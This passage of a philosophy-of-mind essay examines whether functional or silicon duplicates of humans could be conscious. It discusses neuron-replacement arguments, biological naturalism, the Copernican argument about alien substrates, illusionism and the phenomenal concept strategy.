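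In a talk at New York University, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes a bolder view, that the mind is "substrate-neutral". On this view, hardware matters only for practical reasons, and a suitably programmed computer could have the organisation of a human mind without containing proteins or DNA. He asks why anyone should believe this, and mentions that thought experiments about replacing neurons have great intuitive force.

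### Fading experiences

The best-known version of these thought experiments comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Although Chalmers is a dualist, physicalists can use his argument because it concerns which physical systems have experiences in our world, not what experience ultimately is. He defends a principle of organisational invariance: if a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly similar experiences. We specify a functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The grain is fine enough if it fixes everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough for the brain.

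Suppose that a silicon duplicate called Robot feels nothing. Imagine a person watching a basketball game. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same outputs. They then replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, and they continue until no neurons remain. His functional organisation never changes, so his behaviour doesn't either. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache at the start, but by the end he is just like Robot and, by hypothesis, experiences nothing.

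His experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a discontinuity like this.

If consciousness faded along the series, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink and feel only a mild twinge. Joe would still exclaim about the bright red uniforms and complain about his throbbing head. If judging is a matter of functioning in a certain way, he would also sincerely judge that his experiences were vivid. He would be conscious, attentive and fully rational, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the chips make no difference, so he concludes that Robot is conscious.

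Chalmers's argument allows for borderline cases, unlike the fallacious proof that a single grain of sand is a heap, which it resembles a little. That proof relies on the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers objects to Joe because Joe is massively mistaken, not because Joe is only partly conscious.

Some people with brain damage are badly wrong about their own experience. They insist that they can see when they almost certainly have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

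John Searle suggested a different account of what the patient would experience. As the surgery proceeds, he realises with horror that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. On this account, he is right about his experience but has lost control of his behaviour. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be the horrified belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did. The patient's new beliefs would have to be independent of everything happening in his brain, which a physicalist can hardly accept.

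### Dancing experiences

The fading argument does not show that Robot's experiences are the same as ours. Perhaps Robot has a blue experience where we have a red one. Someone halfway between us and Robot might then have a purple experience, and he could still be right about how vivid it is and how it differs from his other experiences.

In a January 2026 podcast interview with Carroll, Ned Block describes a possible real case of inverted experience. Two genetic changes that each cause red-green colour blindness alone would together swap the pigments in two kinds of cone in the eye. On certain assumptions that nobody can test, people with both changes would see red things the way everyone else sees green things. They would act much like everyone else, though Block expects their colour vision to differ in many details. They would therefore not be functional duplicates of other people, so the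 case does not test Chalmers's principle.

Chalmers's second argument concerns true duplicates. Suppose a person has a red experience while his silicon duplicate has a blue one, and surgeons replace the person's brain with silicon 10 per cent at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. At least one pair of neighbouring stages must therefore differ noticeably in experience, even though they differ physically in at most a tenth of the system.

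The person at the earlier of these two stages now receives a copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes the later one. The copy is a backup, but a switch can put it in control in place of the neurons. When someone flips the switch, the person becomes almost exactly like the being at the later stage, so his red experience of an apple turns blue. If someone flips it repeatedly, his experience alternates between red and blue. But his functional organisation stays the same throughout, so he never reacts with surprise or thinks that anything odd has happened, even if he is paying full attention to the apple.

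Chalmers finds this even less credible than Joe's situation. The argument also applies to a duplicate that supposedly feels nothing, since flipping the switch could make an experience alternate between vivid and tepid. He adds that if such changes could go unnoticed, they might be happening to us now, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing while the neurons keep doing the same job.

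Chalmers admits that the argument does not rule out an inversion made up of differences too small to notice, or a change in experiences that nobody is attending to. It also does not rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or its distant history. He considers all of these possibilities arbitrary, and none of them supports the view that a silicon duplicate feels nothing at all.

### What the replacement argument assumes

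Both arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. Our evidence for this comes from ordinary brains, in which experience and functioning change together. When we fall asleep, for example, our experience fades, and so does our ability to describe it. Nobody has observed a case in which the material changed and the functioning did not. An identity theorist who ties experience to neurons, but judgement to function, would expect a person's judgements to stop matching their experience in that case.

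Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, think it reasonable to doubt what a person would report about his experience when chips have replaced only some of his neurons. This seems right, because anyone who needs Chalmers's argument already refuses to take the word of Robot, the silicon duplicate, that it is conscious. They therefore need some reason to trust the word of Joe, the partly replaced person. Chalmers would say the difference is that Joe really is conscious. But the two sides disagree partly about whether a conscious being's judgements stay accurate when chips replace neurons.

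Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing argument equivocates. A critic could make this kind of objection by distinguishing a change in experience from noticing the change. The person in the example doesn't notice a change because Chalmers stipulates that his functioning stays the same, and noticing is part of that functioning. It is a further assumption that his experience must also stay the same. Chalmers suggests that if we ran the experiment, the person's report that nothing had changed would be hard to dispute. But both sides predict this report, so it could not favour either.

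I think Chalmers still shows that someone who denies that Robot is conscious has to believe that experience could fade or change dramatically without any effect on what a healthy person thinks about it. That is a strange view for anyone who thinks introspection tells us that experience is important.

The conclusion is also weaker than functionalism, since it concerns only the laws of our world. The arguments do not show that pain is nothing more than a functional role, which is why Chalmers calls his position "nonreductive functionalism".

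### Simulated storms and simulated brains

Many people resist the functionalist answer because they think a computer could only simulate a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle says that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

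However, simulating some things does reproduce them. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator adding seven and five, it really adds seven and five. Block, who has argued against functionalism for decades, accepts that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. But he thinks consciousness may be more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing one.

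Carroll objected that if the simulated storm contained an accurately simulated person, that person would say he was getting wet. Block responded by restating his point without the word "simulation". In freezing, a liquid becomes a crystalline solid, and a machine can carry out computations that match every step without freezing anything. Block says we don't know whether a machine could likewise carry out the computations that match a conscious mind without being conscious. The storm comparison therefore illustrates Searle's view but gives no reason to accept it. If pain is a pattern of organisation, simulating it would produce real pain, just as simulating addition is adding. If pain is a chemical process, simulating it would no more produce pain than simulating a storm produces rain.

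Kanai and Ma accept that many simulations of a brain would not be conscious, including recordings and files that merely list the brain's connections. Their less obvious example is an "unfolded" circuit. In the two-variable system described earlier, a single part holds the value of *y* and is read and rewritten at every step. An engineer could instead build a long chain with one part for *y* at the first step, another for *y* at the second, and so on. For any run no longer than the chain, the two devices would produce the same outputs. But an experimenter could keep *y* fixed in the original by holding one part still, whereas in the chain she would have to hold a row of parts. The chain would not be conscious if consciousness requires lasting parts that keep influencing one another, but Kanai and Ma leave open whether it does.

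A simulation passes their test if the machine running it realizes the brain's inner causal organisation, in the sense explained earlier. Let *K*(*P*) be the inner causal organisation of a system *P*, and let *Q*(*P*) be its conscious properties. If *Q* depends only on *K*, and a machine *M* has the same organisation as a brain *B*, then

*K*(*M*) ≅ *K*(*B*) implies *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*).

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies. Suppose the difference between two systems' experiences is at most *L* times the difference in their organisation, for some constant *L*. Then a machine whose organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε has experiences that differ from the brain's by less than *L*ε. The important assumptions are that experience depends on organisation and that it doesn't change abruptly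 when the organisation changes slightly.

Their test also leaves open at which level we should describe the machine. A computer running a brain simulation has one organisation at the level of its transistors and perhaps another at the level of its program. According to integrated information theory, only the level with the most integrated information can be conscious, whereas Kanai and Ma allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level. A critic can therefore still argue that a particular simulation lacks something specific that consciousness needs.

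### The China brain and Commander Data

Block's most famous example suggests that the right functional organisation might not be enough for consciousness. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and a few simple instructions. Each person does the job of one small component of a mind, and together they operate an artificial body by remote control. For an hour, the system has the same functional organisation as someone's mind. Block thinks there is at least initial reason to doubt that the system feels anything.

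Chalmers answers that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, yet they do. He also applies his fading argument to this case by imagining tiny people replacing a person's neurons one at a time. Kanai and Ma think that many systems like this would be too slow or too loosely organised to match a brain. If one did match, they think its strangeness would not be a reason to deny that it was conscious.

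The billion people in Block's example cannot replace a hundred billion neurons one for one. If each person does the job of one component, they can only reproduce an organisation coarser than that of the neurons. A functionalist who thinks the neural level matters can therefore deny that Block's system is a duplicate in the relevant sense. The example is most damaging to functionalists who think the coarser organisation is enough.

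In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), Block uses the less bizarre example of Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. He stipulates that Data shares the functional organisation that common sense attributes to people, but not the deeper organisation or materials that underlie it. Very abstract kinds of functionalism, to which Lee also objects, imply that Data is conscious. Block thinks that a physicalist who believes experience is real has no idea what evidence could settle the matter. Humans have both the common-sense organisation and the brain that underlies it, so studying them does not show which of the two a conscious being needs. Block leaves open whether Data has experience, and his example is a problem for anyone who confidently answers either way.

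### Two ways biology could matter

Searle used the name "biological naturalism" for his view that consciousness is a biological process, which the brain produces much as the stomach produces digestion. He allowed that an artificial system might be conscious, but only if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness, which he denied it could get merely by running a program. Other philosophers now use the name for a wider group of views. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* states a thesis called the biological requirement, roughly that having experiences, at least in our world, requires having biological states.

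Someone could believe that consciousness requires living tissue for either of two reasons. She might think that living tissue contributes something to experience besides the functions it performs, so that a silicon duplicate could work exactly as we do but feel nothing. Or she might think that function is all that matters, but that only living tissue can perform the functions in question. In that case no silicon machine would be a functional duplicate, and the biological requirement would be compatible with functionalism.

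Block's recent work is closer to the first position. In his interview with Carroll, he explains the distinction between roles and realizers in his 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* A realizer is whatever carries out a role, as gears or electronic circuits can carry out addition. Block finds the view that consciousness requires a certain kind of realizer just as plausible as the view that the right computational role is enough, though he says he does not have strong evidence for the realizer view. According to lukstafi's summary of the paper in *Phenomenal Consciousness as Mode of Being*, we have to decide whether to extrapolate from the roles in our own case or from the biology. Extrapolating from roles makes consciousness more plausible in AI systems, while extrapolating from biology makes it more plausible in animals with very simple minds.

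Block denies that the material itself matters. Our neurons use ions such as calcium and potassium, but he suggests that neurons with different ions might support consciousness if their mechanisms were similar. This makes his view harder to distinguish from functionalism. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that a realizer presumably has a role of its own. An ion channel matters to a neuron because of what it lets in and when, and another device might do the same thing. If that device would support consciousness equally well, Block's view is a kind of functionalism about smaller parts. Otherwise, he needs to identify something about the channel that matters apart from what it does.

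The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness more closely to life. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for arguing against the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Seth emphasises processes such as autopoiesis, in which a living system continually produces and maintains its own parts.

It isn't clear whether Seth thinks that this process matters because of what it does. Block describes him as thinking that the material is important, but *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* presents him as holding an intermediate view that allows some flexibility. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* says it is often unclear which of Seth's considerations the argument is supposed to rest on. If self-maintenance matters, it is a function that a machine might have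 if it really maintained itself, but that a simulation would not have if it only described self-maintenance.

Cao defends the second position. She argues that a function limits which materials can perform it, and that the brain's functions are much more demanding than philosophers supposed when they thought of neurons as simple switches. ATP, which cells use to store energy, also carries signals between neurons. Nitric oxide spreads through the tissue and affects how cells respond. Glial cells, once regarded as mere support for neurons, help control how fruit flies react when startled. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to send and receive all these signals at the right speed, and change in the right ways over time.

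Cao argues that a computer simulation that calculates what a neuron would have done might be possible in theory but still impossible to run in the time and space available inside a head. Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. She makes a similar point about colour. Being grey is not one of the brain's functions, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green functional duplicate would be impossible.

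Cao says that her view is not a brute identity theory, because her reasons for requiring biology are functionalist. She also says that it is compatible with organisational invariance, as does Mogensen in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers could be right that every functional duplicate of a person would be conscious, even if a duplicate could only be made of neurons or similar cells. His principle would then be true, but we could not use it to show that any silicon machine is conscious.

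Cao's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could make an exact duplicate from silicon, but how much this matters depends on how much of the brain's detail is relevant to experience. Our own brains change constantly without any obvious effect on what pain feels like. Cao quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air swirls through it. If experience depends on a stable pattern of this kind, an artificial system might share the pattern without copying every molecule. Cao seems less hopeful than Chirimuuta that different materials could share such patterns, though she is more optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities than a whole mind.

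### Other chemistries and other minds

Even if only neurons could produce a mind like ours, other materials might produce other kinds of conscious mind. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the objections to neuron replacement and try to show this in another way:

- The universe contains, over its lifetime, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
- These species have substantially different substrates.
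- Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.
- So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated, in their sense, if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not it is conscious. Their figure of a thousand requires only one technological civilisation for every billion galaxies. In one survey of scientific estimates, the median was more than one per galaxy, although some astrobiologists think we may be alone.

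On their definition, two species have substantially different substrates if they have different basic chemical building blocks. Researchers have found thousands of alternative sets of amino acids that seem to match ours in some useful respects. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon might serve some of the functions that oxygen and nitrogen serve in our bodies, though carbon would probably still have to form the long chains.

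The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. Similarly, Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should assume that we are not privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings in having consciousness. If only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky. If 20 per cent were conscious, or 200 species out of a thousand, it would be surprising if all 200 shared our chemistry, since we have no reason to think that our chemistry is special or that species without it would lack some important function.

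One could object that only conscious beings can discover that they are conscious, so every being that does will be among the lucky ones, however rare consciousness is. We may therefore learn little from our own case about how common it is. Pober and Schwitzgebel could still say it is simpler to suppose that different chemistries can support consciousness than that only ours can. I find this more convincing than the appeal to luck, but it depends on treating complex behaviour as the best guide to which beings resemble us in the relevant way. They report that Block thinks we need to find a biological or functional similarity to human beings at the right level of detail.

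The conclusion is also modest. Someone who thinks that only living things are conscious can accept it, because the aliens in the argument would all have evolved and would presumably all have metabolisms. None of them need be a functional duplicate of a human. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their argument gives us no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept several different substrates, we need a reason to exclude silicon if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

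### A dilemma about the duplicate

Suppose that engineers build a silicon duplicate that matches an injured person at whatever level of detail the functionalist requires. If the duplicate is in pain, it feels that pain rather than having an unfelt state with the same function, so there is no gap between it and the person.

If the duplicate isn't in pain, there is a gap between it and the person, but the gap can't lie in what the duplicate's states do at that level. A physicalist also can't say that the person has an extra non-physical ingredient. The difference has to lie in what carries out the function, such as ions moving through living cells in one case and electrons moving through silicon in the other. But the processes in a mechanical clock and a digital clock also differ, so the physicalist has to explain why this difference would be one of the deepest in nature.

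In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a June 2026 blog post, Schwitzgebel raises a related difficulty. He imagines two systems that both learn flexibly, use sophisticated language, cooperate with others and give up small gains for distant goals. If only one of them is conscious, because of its low-level biology, consciousness no longer seems an important psychological property. He does not rule this out, but he thinks biological naturalists need to argue for it. They could reply that pain is important because of how it feels, not what it does. But if how it feels just is a certain biological process, they still have to explain why this process differs so profoundly from another that performs the same function.

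Cao doubts that anyone could build the duplicate, but her position still faces the dilemma. Engineers could build a machine that cried out when injured, protected the damaged part and learned to avoid the cause, while lacking much of the fine detail of a nervous system. If the machine felt nothing, the missing detail would explain why. We would then have to ask why that detail should make such a big difference between the machine's state and ours. The answer may one day affect how we ought to treat software.

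## Illusionism, and why the gap seems so wide

Physicalists who can't say what would make pain so different from an unfelt state with the same function can ask why people are so sure the two differ deeply. If something about the way we think about our own minds would convince us of a deep difference whether or not there was one, there may be none. Illusionists give the most radical answer of this kind, that nobody has ever had a felt state, in the sense philosophers usually intend, and that introspection only makes it seem as if we have.

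### What strong illusionists claim

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) introduces illusionism by comparing consciousness with psychokinesis. Suppose some people seem to move objects with their minds. Scientists might accept that they do and revise physics to include psychic forces. They might accept it but explain it using known forces such as electromagnetism. Or they might decide that nobody is moving anything with their mind, and try to find out how the trick works.

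Frankish thinks we have the same choice about phenomenal properties, the supposed felt qualities of experience. Radical realists, including dualists, accept that these properties exist and think science must change greatly to accommodate them. Conservative realists, including most physicalists, accept that they exist but expect to explain them with roughly the science we have. Strong illusionists deny that they exist and try to explain why they seem to exist.

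When someone burns her hand, her brain represents where the damage is and how bad it is. Her attention shifts to the hand, she becomes afraid, and she wants to pull away. Illusionists accept all of this, but add that introspection misses most of the detail and represents the whole state as having a single, simple inner quality. Frankish calls the physical property that usually triggers this misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal". It has no felt quality, so it poses no special problem for science.

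Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this approach, compared consciousness to the display on a computer screen. Nothing inside the machine looks like a folder or a pointer, but these images let us control the machine without understanding how it works. According to Frankish, Dennett thought the comparison was limited because the brain has no inner screen or viewer. The illusion consists in what many unconscious processes lead a person to believe, say and do.

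Illusionists can still treat complaints of pain as meaningful, because the complaints may reliably track an important state of the brain. Frankish accepts that we are zombies in the technical sense that we lack phenomenal properties, but he thinks we still have an inner life. In his view, having an inner life consists in being aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of phenomenal properties, and zombies would be aware of their states in exactly this way. He thinks that when we imagine a zombie with no inner life, we are mistakenly imagining a creature whose introspection works differently from ours.

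Strong illusionism therefore removes the big difference in the most puzzling case, that of an injured person and a duplicate whose introspection works in the same way. On this view, both lack phenomenal properties but are convinced that they have them. A machine that responded to damage but could not represent its own states would differ from us only in what it could do.

### Whether the illusion is believable

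Most people first object that illusionists deny what they should be explaining, since pain is not a theory invented to explain why people scream. Frankish replies that our reports about pain are data but might be false. He thinks a realist can rule this out only if our access to pain does not depend on any causal process, since causal processes can go wrong. Chalmers accepts something like this, and says that we are directly acquainted with our experiences.

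Frankish argues that acquaintance would be useless, because a person must represent a pain to remember, describe or think about it, and representations can be inaccurate. Even if acquaintance gave her certainty, she could not pass it on to anything she thinks or says. This argument shows that our beliefs about pain might be mistaken, but not that they are. A realist can give up certainty and still say that introspection is very strong evidence.

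Frankish thinks introspection is wrong because phenomenal properties seem impossible to explain physically and can be detected only from one point of view. He says the simplest explanation for something like that is usually that it is an illusion. But a dualist will say the same facts show that physical science is incomplete, and a type-B physicalist will say they arise because we have two ways of thinking about one state. Frankish's inference will mainly persuade people who already find these alternatives unattractive.

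Another objection is that seeming to be in pain just is being in pain. Frankish distinguishes two meanings of "seeming to be in pain". If it means having a state that feels like pain, it can't occur without a feeling. If it means representing oneself as being in pain, it might occur without one, as long as the representation doesn't itself have a felt quality.

In *The illusion of conscious experience* (2019), François Kammerer argues that illusionists have underestimated this objection. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People easily accept that the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. They can also imagine that they are hallucinating their own hands, though they are sure they aren't. But most people can't clearly conceive of a case where it seems to them that they are in pain and they aren't.

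Kammerer distinguishes this from misjudging one's experience. A student joining a fraternity is blindfolded and expects a razor at his throat. When an icicle touches him, he judges that he is in pain, then realises he only felt cold. We can easily understand his mistake. It is much harder to understand how everything could have seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain when he felt no pain even for a moment.

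Kammerer suggests that we find this hard because introspection uses an inbuilt theory of mind that makes an illusory experience look contradictory. The important parts of the theory are:

- Things appear to people because of inner states, which are their experiences.
- An experience makes something appear by resembling it more closely than any other state the person could be in.

Suppose that an experience of red appears to someone. According to the theory, she must be in the state that most closely resembles an experience of red. That state is an experience of red itself, so she must really be having one. Anyone who thinks about the mind this way will find illusionism absurd, even if no real state works as the theory describes.

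Kammerer offers this as a possible explanation and does not claim experimental evidence for it. It would give illusionists an answer to people who reject their view because it sounds crazy. But realists could accept his account of how introspection works and still think the inbuilt theory correctly rules out illusory experiences.

### Weak illusionism

Weak illusionists believe that experience exists but is not quite as it seems. Many physicalists who would never call themselves illusionists hold some version of this view. They say pain is real and felt, but introspection misleads us into thinking it is simple, private, impossible to describe or known with certainty. *Sceptical Alternatives*, a paper that criticises Frankish, defends a similar position called modest realism, and recommends that we keep believing in experiences but thoroughly re-examine our judgements about them.

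Frankish doubts that weak illusionism is a stable position. He asks what weak illusionists mean when they say that pain is still felt, once everything they regard as an illusion is removed. If they mean only that a physical state causes us to think we have feelings, they agree with him. If they mean more, they have to say what more and explain it physically. He thinks many physicalists explain why a creature would judge that it had experiences, and then present this as an explanation of the experiences themselves.

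In *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024), Kammerer says that every plausible physicalist theory includes some illusion, and that some include enough to make the difference between weak and strong illusionism merely verbal. He still prefers the strong version. In *Defining consciousness and denying its existence. Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla* (2025), he argues that even an apparently harmless definition of phenomenal consciousness brings in the assumptions that make it hard to fit into the physical world. He therefore thinks physicalists should openly deny that phenomenal consciousness exists rather than redefine it so that they can say it does.

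James Tartaglia agrees in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?* (2016) that there is no defensible position between illusionism and the rejection of physicalism. But he rejects physicalism while also accepting that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. He also objects that physicalist illusionism leaves our inclinations to make judgements about consciousness without any rational basis.

Weak illusionism is enough to threaten the intuition of a big difference. Someone might think pain differs enormously from an unfelt state because pain seems to have a simple inner quality that no arrangement of parts could have. If weak illusionism is true, pain exists but has no such quality, so this person would need another reason to believe in the difference.

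### An argument that realist physicalism is unstable

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that compares consciousness to gold argues that physicalists should give up realism, by which it means the belief that there are deep facts about which things are conscious. A deep fact, in this sense, is there to be discovered beneath appearances, and is supposed to be "extra", so that we could know everything about how a brain works and still wonder whether it was conscious.

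The essay first considers what a physicalist could say pain is. It can't just be whatever makes people pull their hands away, because someone can be in pain and keep still. It can't be the belief that something is wrong, because it seems the pain would remain if the belief went away. Combining the behaviour, the beliefs and other effects doesn't seem to help either, because all these suggestions seem to describe what accompanies pain and leave out the pain itself.

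The essay then sets out four positions, depending on whether there are deep facts to explain and what sort of explanation we should expect:

| | Deep facts about consciousness | No deep facts about consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| **Radically new scientific ideas** | No one has any such idea, and it is hard to see how one could satisfy a realist | Nothing is left that would require such ideas |
| **Familiar ideas from psychology and neuroscience** | Whatever the explanation, the deep facts seem able to vary independently of it | The only position that the essay accepts |

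Someone who expects a radically new explanation can point out that physicists needed quantum theory to explain puzzles about light and atoms. The essay's answer is that physicists could at least propose models that would have explained those puzzles if true. In the case of consciousness, we can't describe even a false physical theory that would explain why pain feels as it does. Most physicalists hold the position that combines familiar science with deep facts. According to the essay, they will never be satisfied, because they will respond to every explanation by saying it leaves out the experience itself.

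The remaining position is strong illusionism or something close to it. The essay admits that this is hard to believe, and its author can't look at a blue sky without being convinced that the colour has a raw inner quality.

A type-B physicalist can reject the argument by denying that an identity has to feel explanatory. Neuroscientists might discover that pain is a certain brain process by finding that the two always occur together and have the same causes and effects. People might still feel that the theory left something out, but that feeling would be a fact about their psychology, not evidence against the theory. Frankish acknowledges that physicalists can take this position if they accept an explanatory gap, but he thinks some would rather treat phenomenal consciousness as an illusion they can explain than accept it as real and unexplained.

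The essay compares this reply to the Catholic doctrine that a wafer literally becomes the body of Christ while keeping all the observable properties of bread. Nobody can disprove the claim, but it doesn't connect with any account of what bread and bodies are. The comparison seems unfair to type-B physicalists. If pain is a brain process, we should expect drugs that alter the process to alter the pain, and we can understand how pain makes people scream. The doctrine makes no such predictions.

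The argument works better against physicalists who think the facts about consciousness really are extra. A type-B physicalist thinks they only seem extra. She can still believe that scientists might discover which animals feel pain, but she has given up part of what made consciousness seem so unlike everything else.

### The comparison with life

Illusionists often support their view by pointing to the history of biology. As the essay acknowledges, that history is more complicated than the usual story that chemistry made a vital force unnecessary. The geologist James Hutton thought the force that animates living things was a physical organising principle, while Henri Bergson introduced his *élan vital* in 1907 mainly to explain the creativity of evolution. Still, once biologists no longer needed a vital force, they also stopped expecting all living things to share one essence. A virologist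 who knows everything about how a virus works may see no point in asking whether it is really alive.

Life can still be a fairly natural category. In 1944, Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that living things must store hereditary information in a stable, non-repeating structure, which he called an "aperiodic crystal". DNA turned out to have such a structure. In the case of consciousness, a mechanism that explains why creatures believe they have experiences might also turn out to be a fairly natural category.

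The main objection to the comparison is that life never seemed directly present to us in the way that experience does. People believed in a vital force because they could not see how matter alone could grow, heal and reproduce. The force was a hypothesis about what caused these things, so they had no reason to believe in it once biologists had found the real causes. By contrast, people don't infer that they are in pain in order to explain why they are screaming. They would still think the pain needed explaining if they knew every cause of the scream.

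Illusionists can reply that this only tells us where the two beliefs come from. The idea of a vital force came from observing plants and animals and the idea of an inner quality comes from introspection, but either source could mislead us. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the comparison less useful. The success of biology shows that something can seem to resist physical explanation and later be explained physically, but it gives us no example of something that seemed directly present to everyone and turned out not to exist. Illusionists therefore need an independent reason to distrust introspection, and the best one would be a convincing explanation of how it misleads us.

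### Papineau's intuition of distinctness

Papineau thinks that even convinced physicalists feel that pain must be separate from any brain process. He calls this the intuition of distinctness and suggests that it arises from a difference between two ways of thinking.

When we think about pain in the ordinary way, we usually feel it, remember it or imagine it, and remembering a toothache is a little like having one. When we think about the activity of certain neurons, we may picture cells and fibres, but we feel nothing like a toothache. So if someone tells us that the toothache is the activity of those neurons, we can easily conclude that the neural description has left out the pain.

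Papineau uses the term "antipathetic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a neural description doesn't refer to a pain because it doesn't contain or produce one. The description might still refer to a pain, just as the word "fire" refers to something hot without being hot. The same mistake might make functional duplicates seem very different from us. When we read about a machine that registers damage and tries to avoid it, we feel no pain, so we suppose that the machine feels none either.

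However, the lack of feeling when we think of a state in neural or functional terms can't be the whole explanation. Thinking of "the worst sensation I had last Tuesday" doesn't feel like toothache either, but anyone will readily accept that the sensation was a toothache. Something else about neural and functional descriptions must make us resist the identity.

One possible explanation for why the gap seems so wide is that nobody can derive truths about experience from physical truths by reasoning alone. Papineau, in *Response to Chalmers*, calls this the "derivability gap", and finds it strange that Chalmers leaves it out of his list of possible explanations for our puzzlement, since Chalmers thinks it is what makes the problem hard. But a derivability gap isn't enough to puzzle us. We can't derive the fact that Judy Garland is Frances Gumm either, but we easily believe it once someone tells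 us. Papineau therefore needs the intuition of distinctness to explain why pain is different.

If Papineau is right about where the intuition comes from, we would have it whether or not pain was a brain process, so it isn't evidence that the two are distinct. But explaining the intuition does not show that it is false. Dualists also have to think about pain by imagining it and about neurons by picturing them, so they would fall into the same habit of thought even if their theory were true.

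### The phenomenal concept strategy

Papineau's proposal belongs to a family of replies called the phenomenal concept strategy. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet describe how its defenders explain the facts dualists cite, such as our ability to conceive of zombies, by appealing to the special concepts we use to think about our own experience.

Brian Loar illustrated one kind of special concept with a traveller who finds an unfamiliar succulent in the Californian desert. She learns to recognise more plants of the same kind and thinks of each as "one of those", without knowing their name or biology. If our concept of pain is like this, we can use it whenever a pain occurs, but it has no built-in connection with ideas about neurons or functions. We could then know everything about the neurons and still be unable to work out that they amounted to pain.

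Other versions tie our concepts of experiences more closely to the experiences themselves. Papineau has compared the concept of pain to a quotation, as if we thought "that state: ___" and filled the blank with a pain or an image of one. Katalin Balog similarly holds that an actual experience is part of the concept we use to think about it. Both proposals are meant to explain why thinking about pain seems to reveal so much more than a physical description does.

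Chalmers has a general argument against the strategy. Let *P* be the complete physical truth about the world and let *C* be whatever feature of our psychology is supposed to explain the gap. Either we can conceive of *P* without *C*, or we can't.

- If we can, then *C* is as hard to explain physically as experience was, and nothing has been gained.
- If we can't, then zombies have *C* as well. But zombies don't share our situation, because they are wrong when they claim to be conscious and we are right. So *C* can't explain our situation.

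Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy by arguing that a zombie would be right to say "I am conscious". It would be referring to whatever state plays the corresponding part in its own psychology, which we might call a "schmenomenal" state, and it does have such states. Its beliefs are about different things from ours, but it is as well placed as we are to know that they are true.

This reply depends on what we think we know about our own experience. A physicalist may accept that a zombie's beliefs would be as well justified as ours, especially since she thinks zombies are impossible. Chalmers thinks we know something no zombie could know, and he will say the strategy leaves it out. The argument and the reply therefore give physicalists and dualists little reason to change their minds about the strategy.

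Illusionists also object to the strategy. Frankish points out that if our concept of pain only referred to "this something", we would not find it odd that the something was physical. We find it odd because we think of pain as having a certain feel. Defenders of the strategy must then either explain how that feel could be physical or agree that the concept misrepresents pain. *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog's realist response to Frankish, describes him as defending illusionism as the least unpalatable of three defective positions.

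The strategy would undermine one argument for the big difference intuition without casting doubt on pain itself. Someone may think pain must differ profoundly from an unfelt functional state because she can easily imagine having one without the other. If her concepts would let her imagine this however similar the states were, she can't infer from it how different they are. An identity theorist could still believe in a profound difference for some other reason.

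### The meta-problem

Chalmers's "meta-problem of consciousness" is the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is so puzzling. People say "explaining behaviour doesn't explain consciousness", and saying this is itself behaviour. So a neuroscientist who understood the whole brain should in principle be able to explain why a philosopher typed those words. If physics is complete, she will not need to mention anything non-physical.

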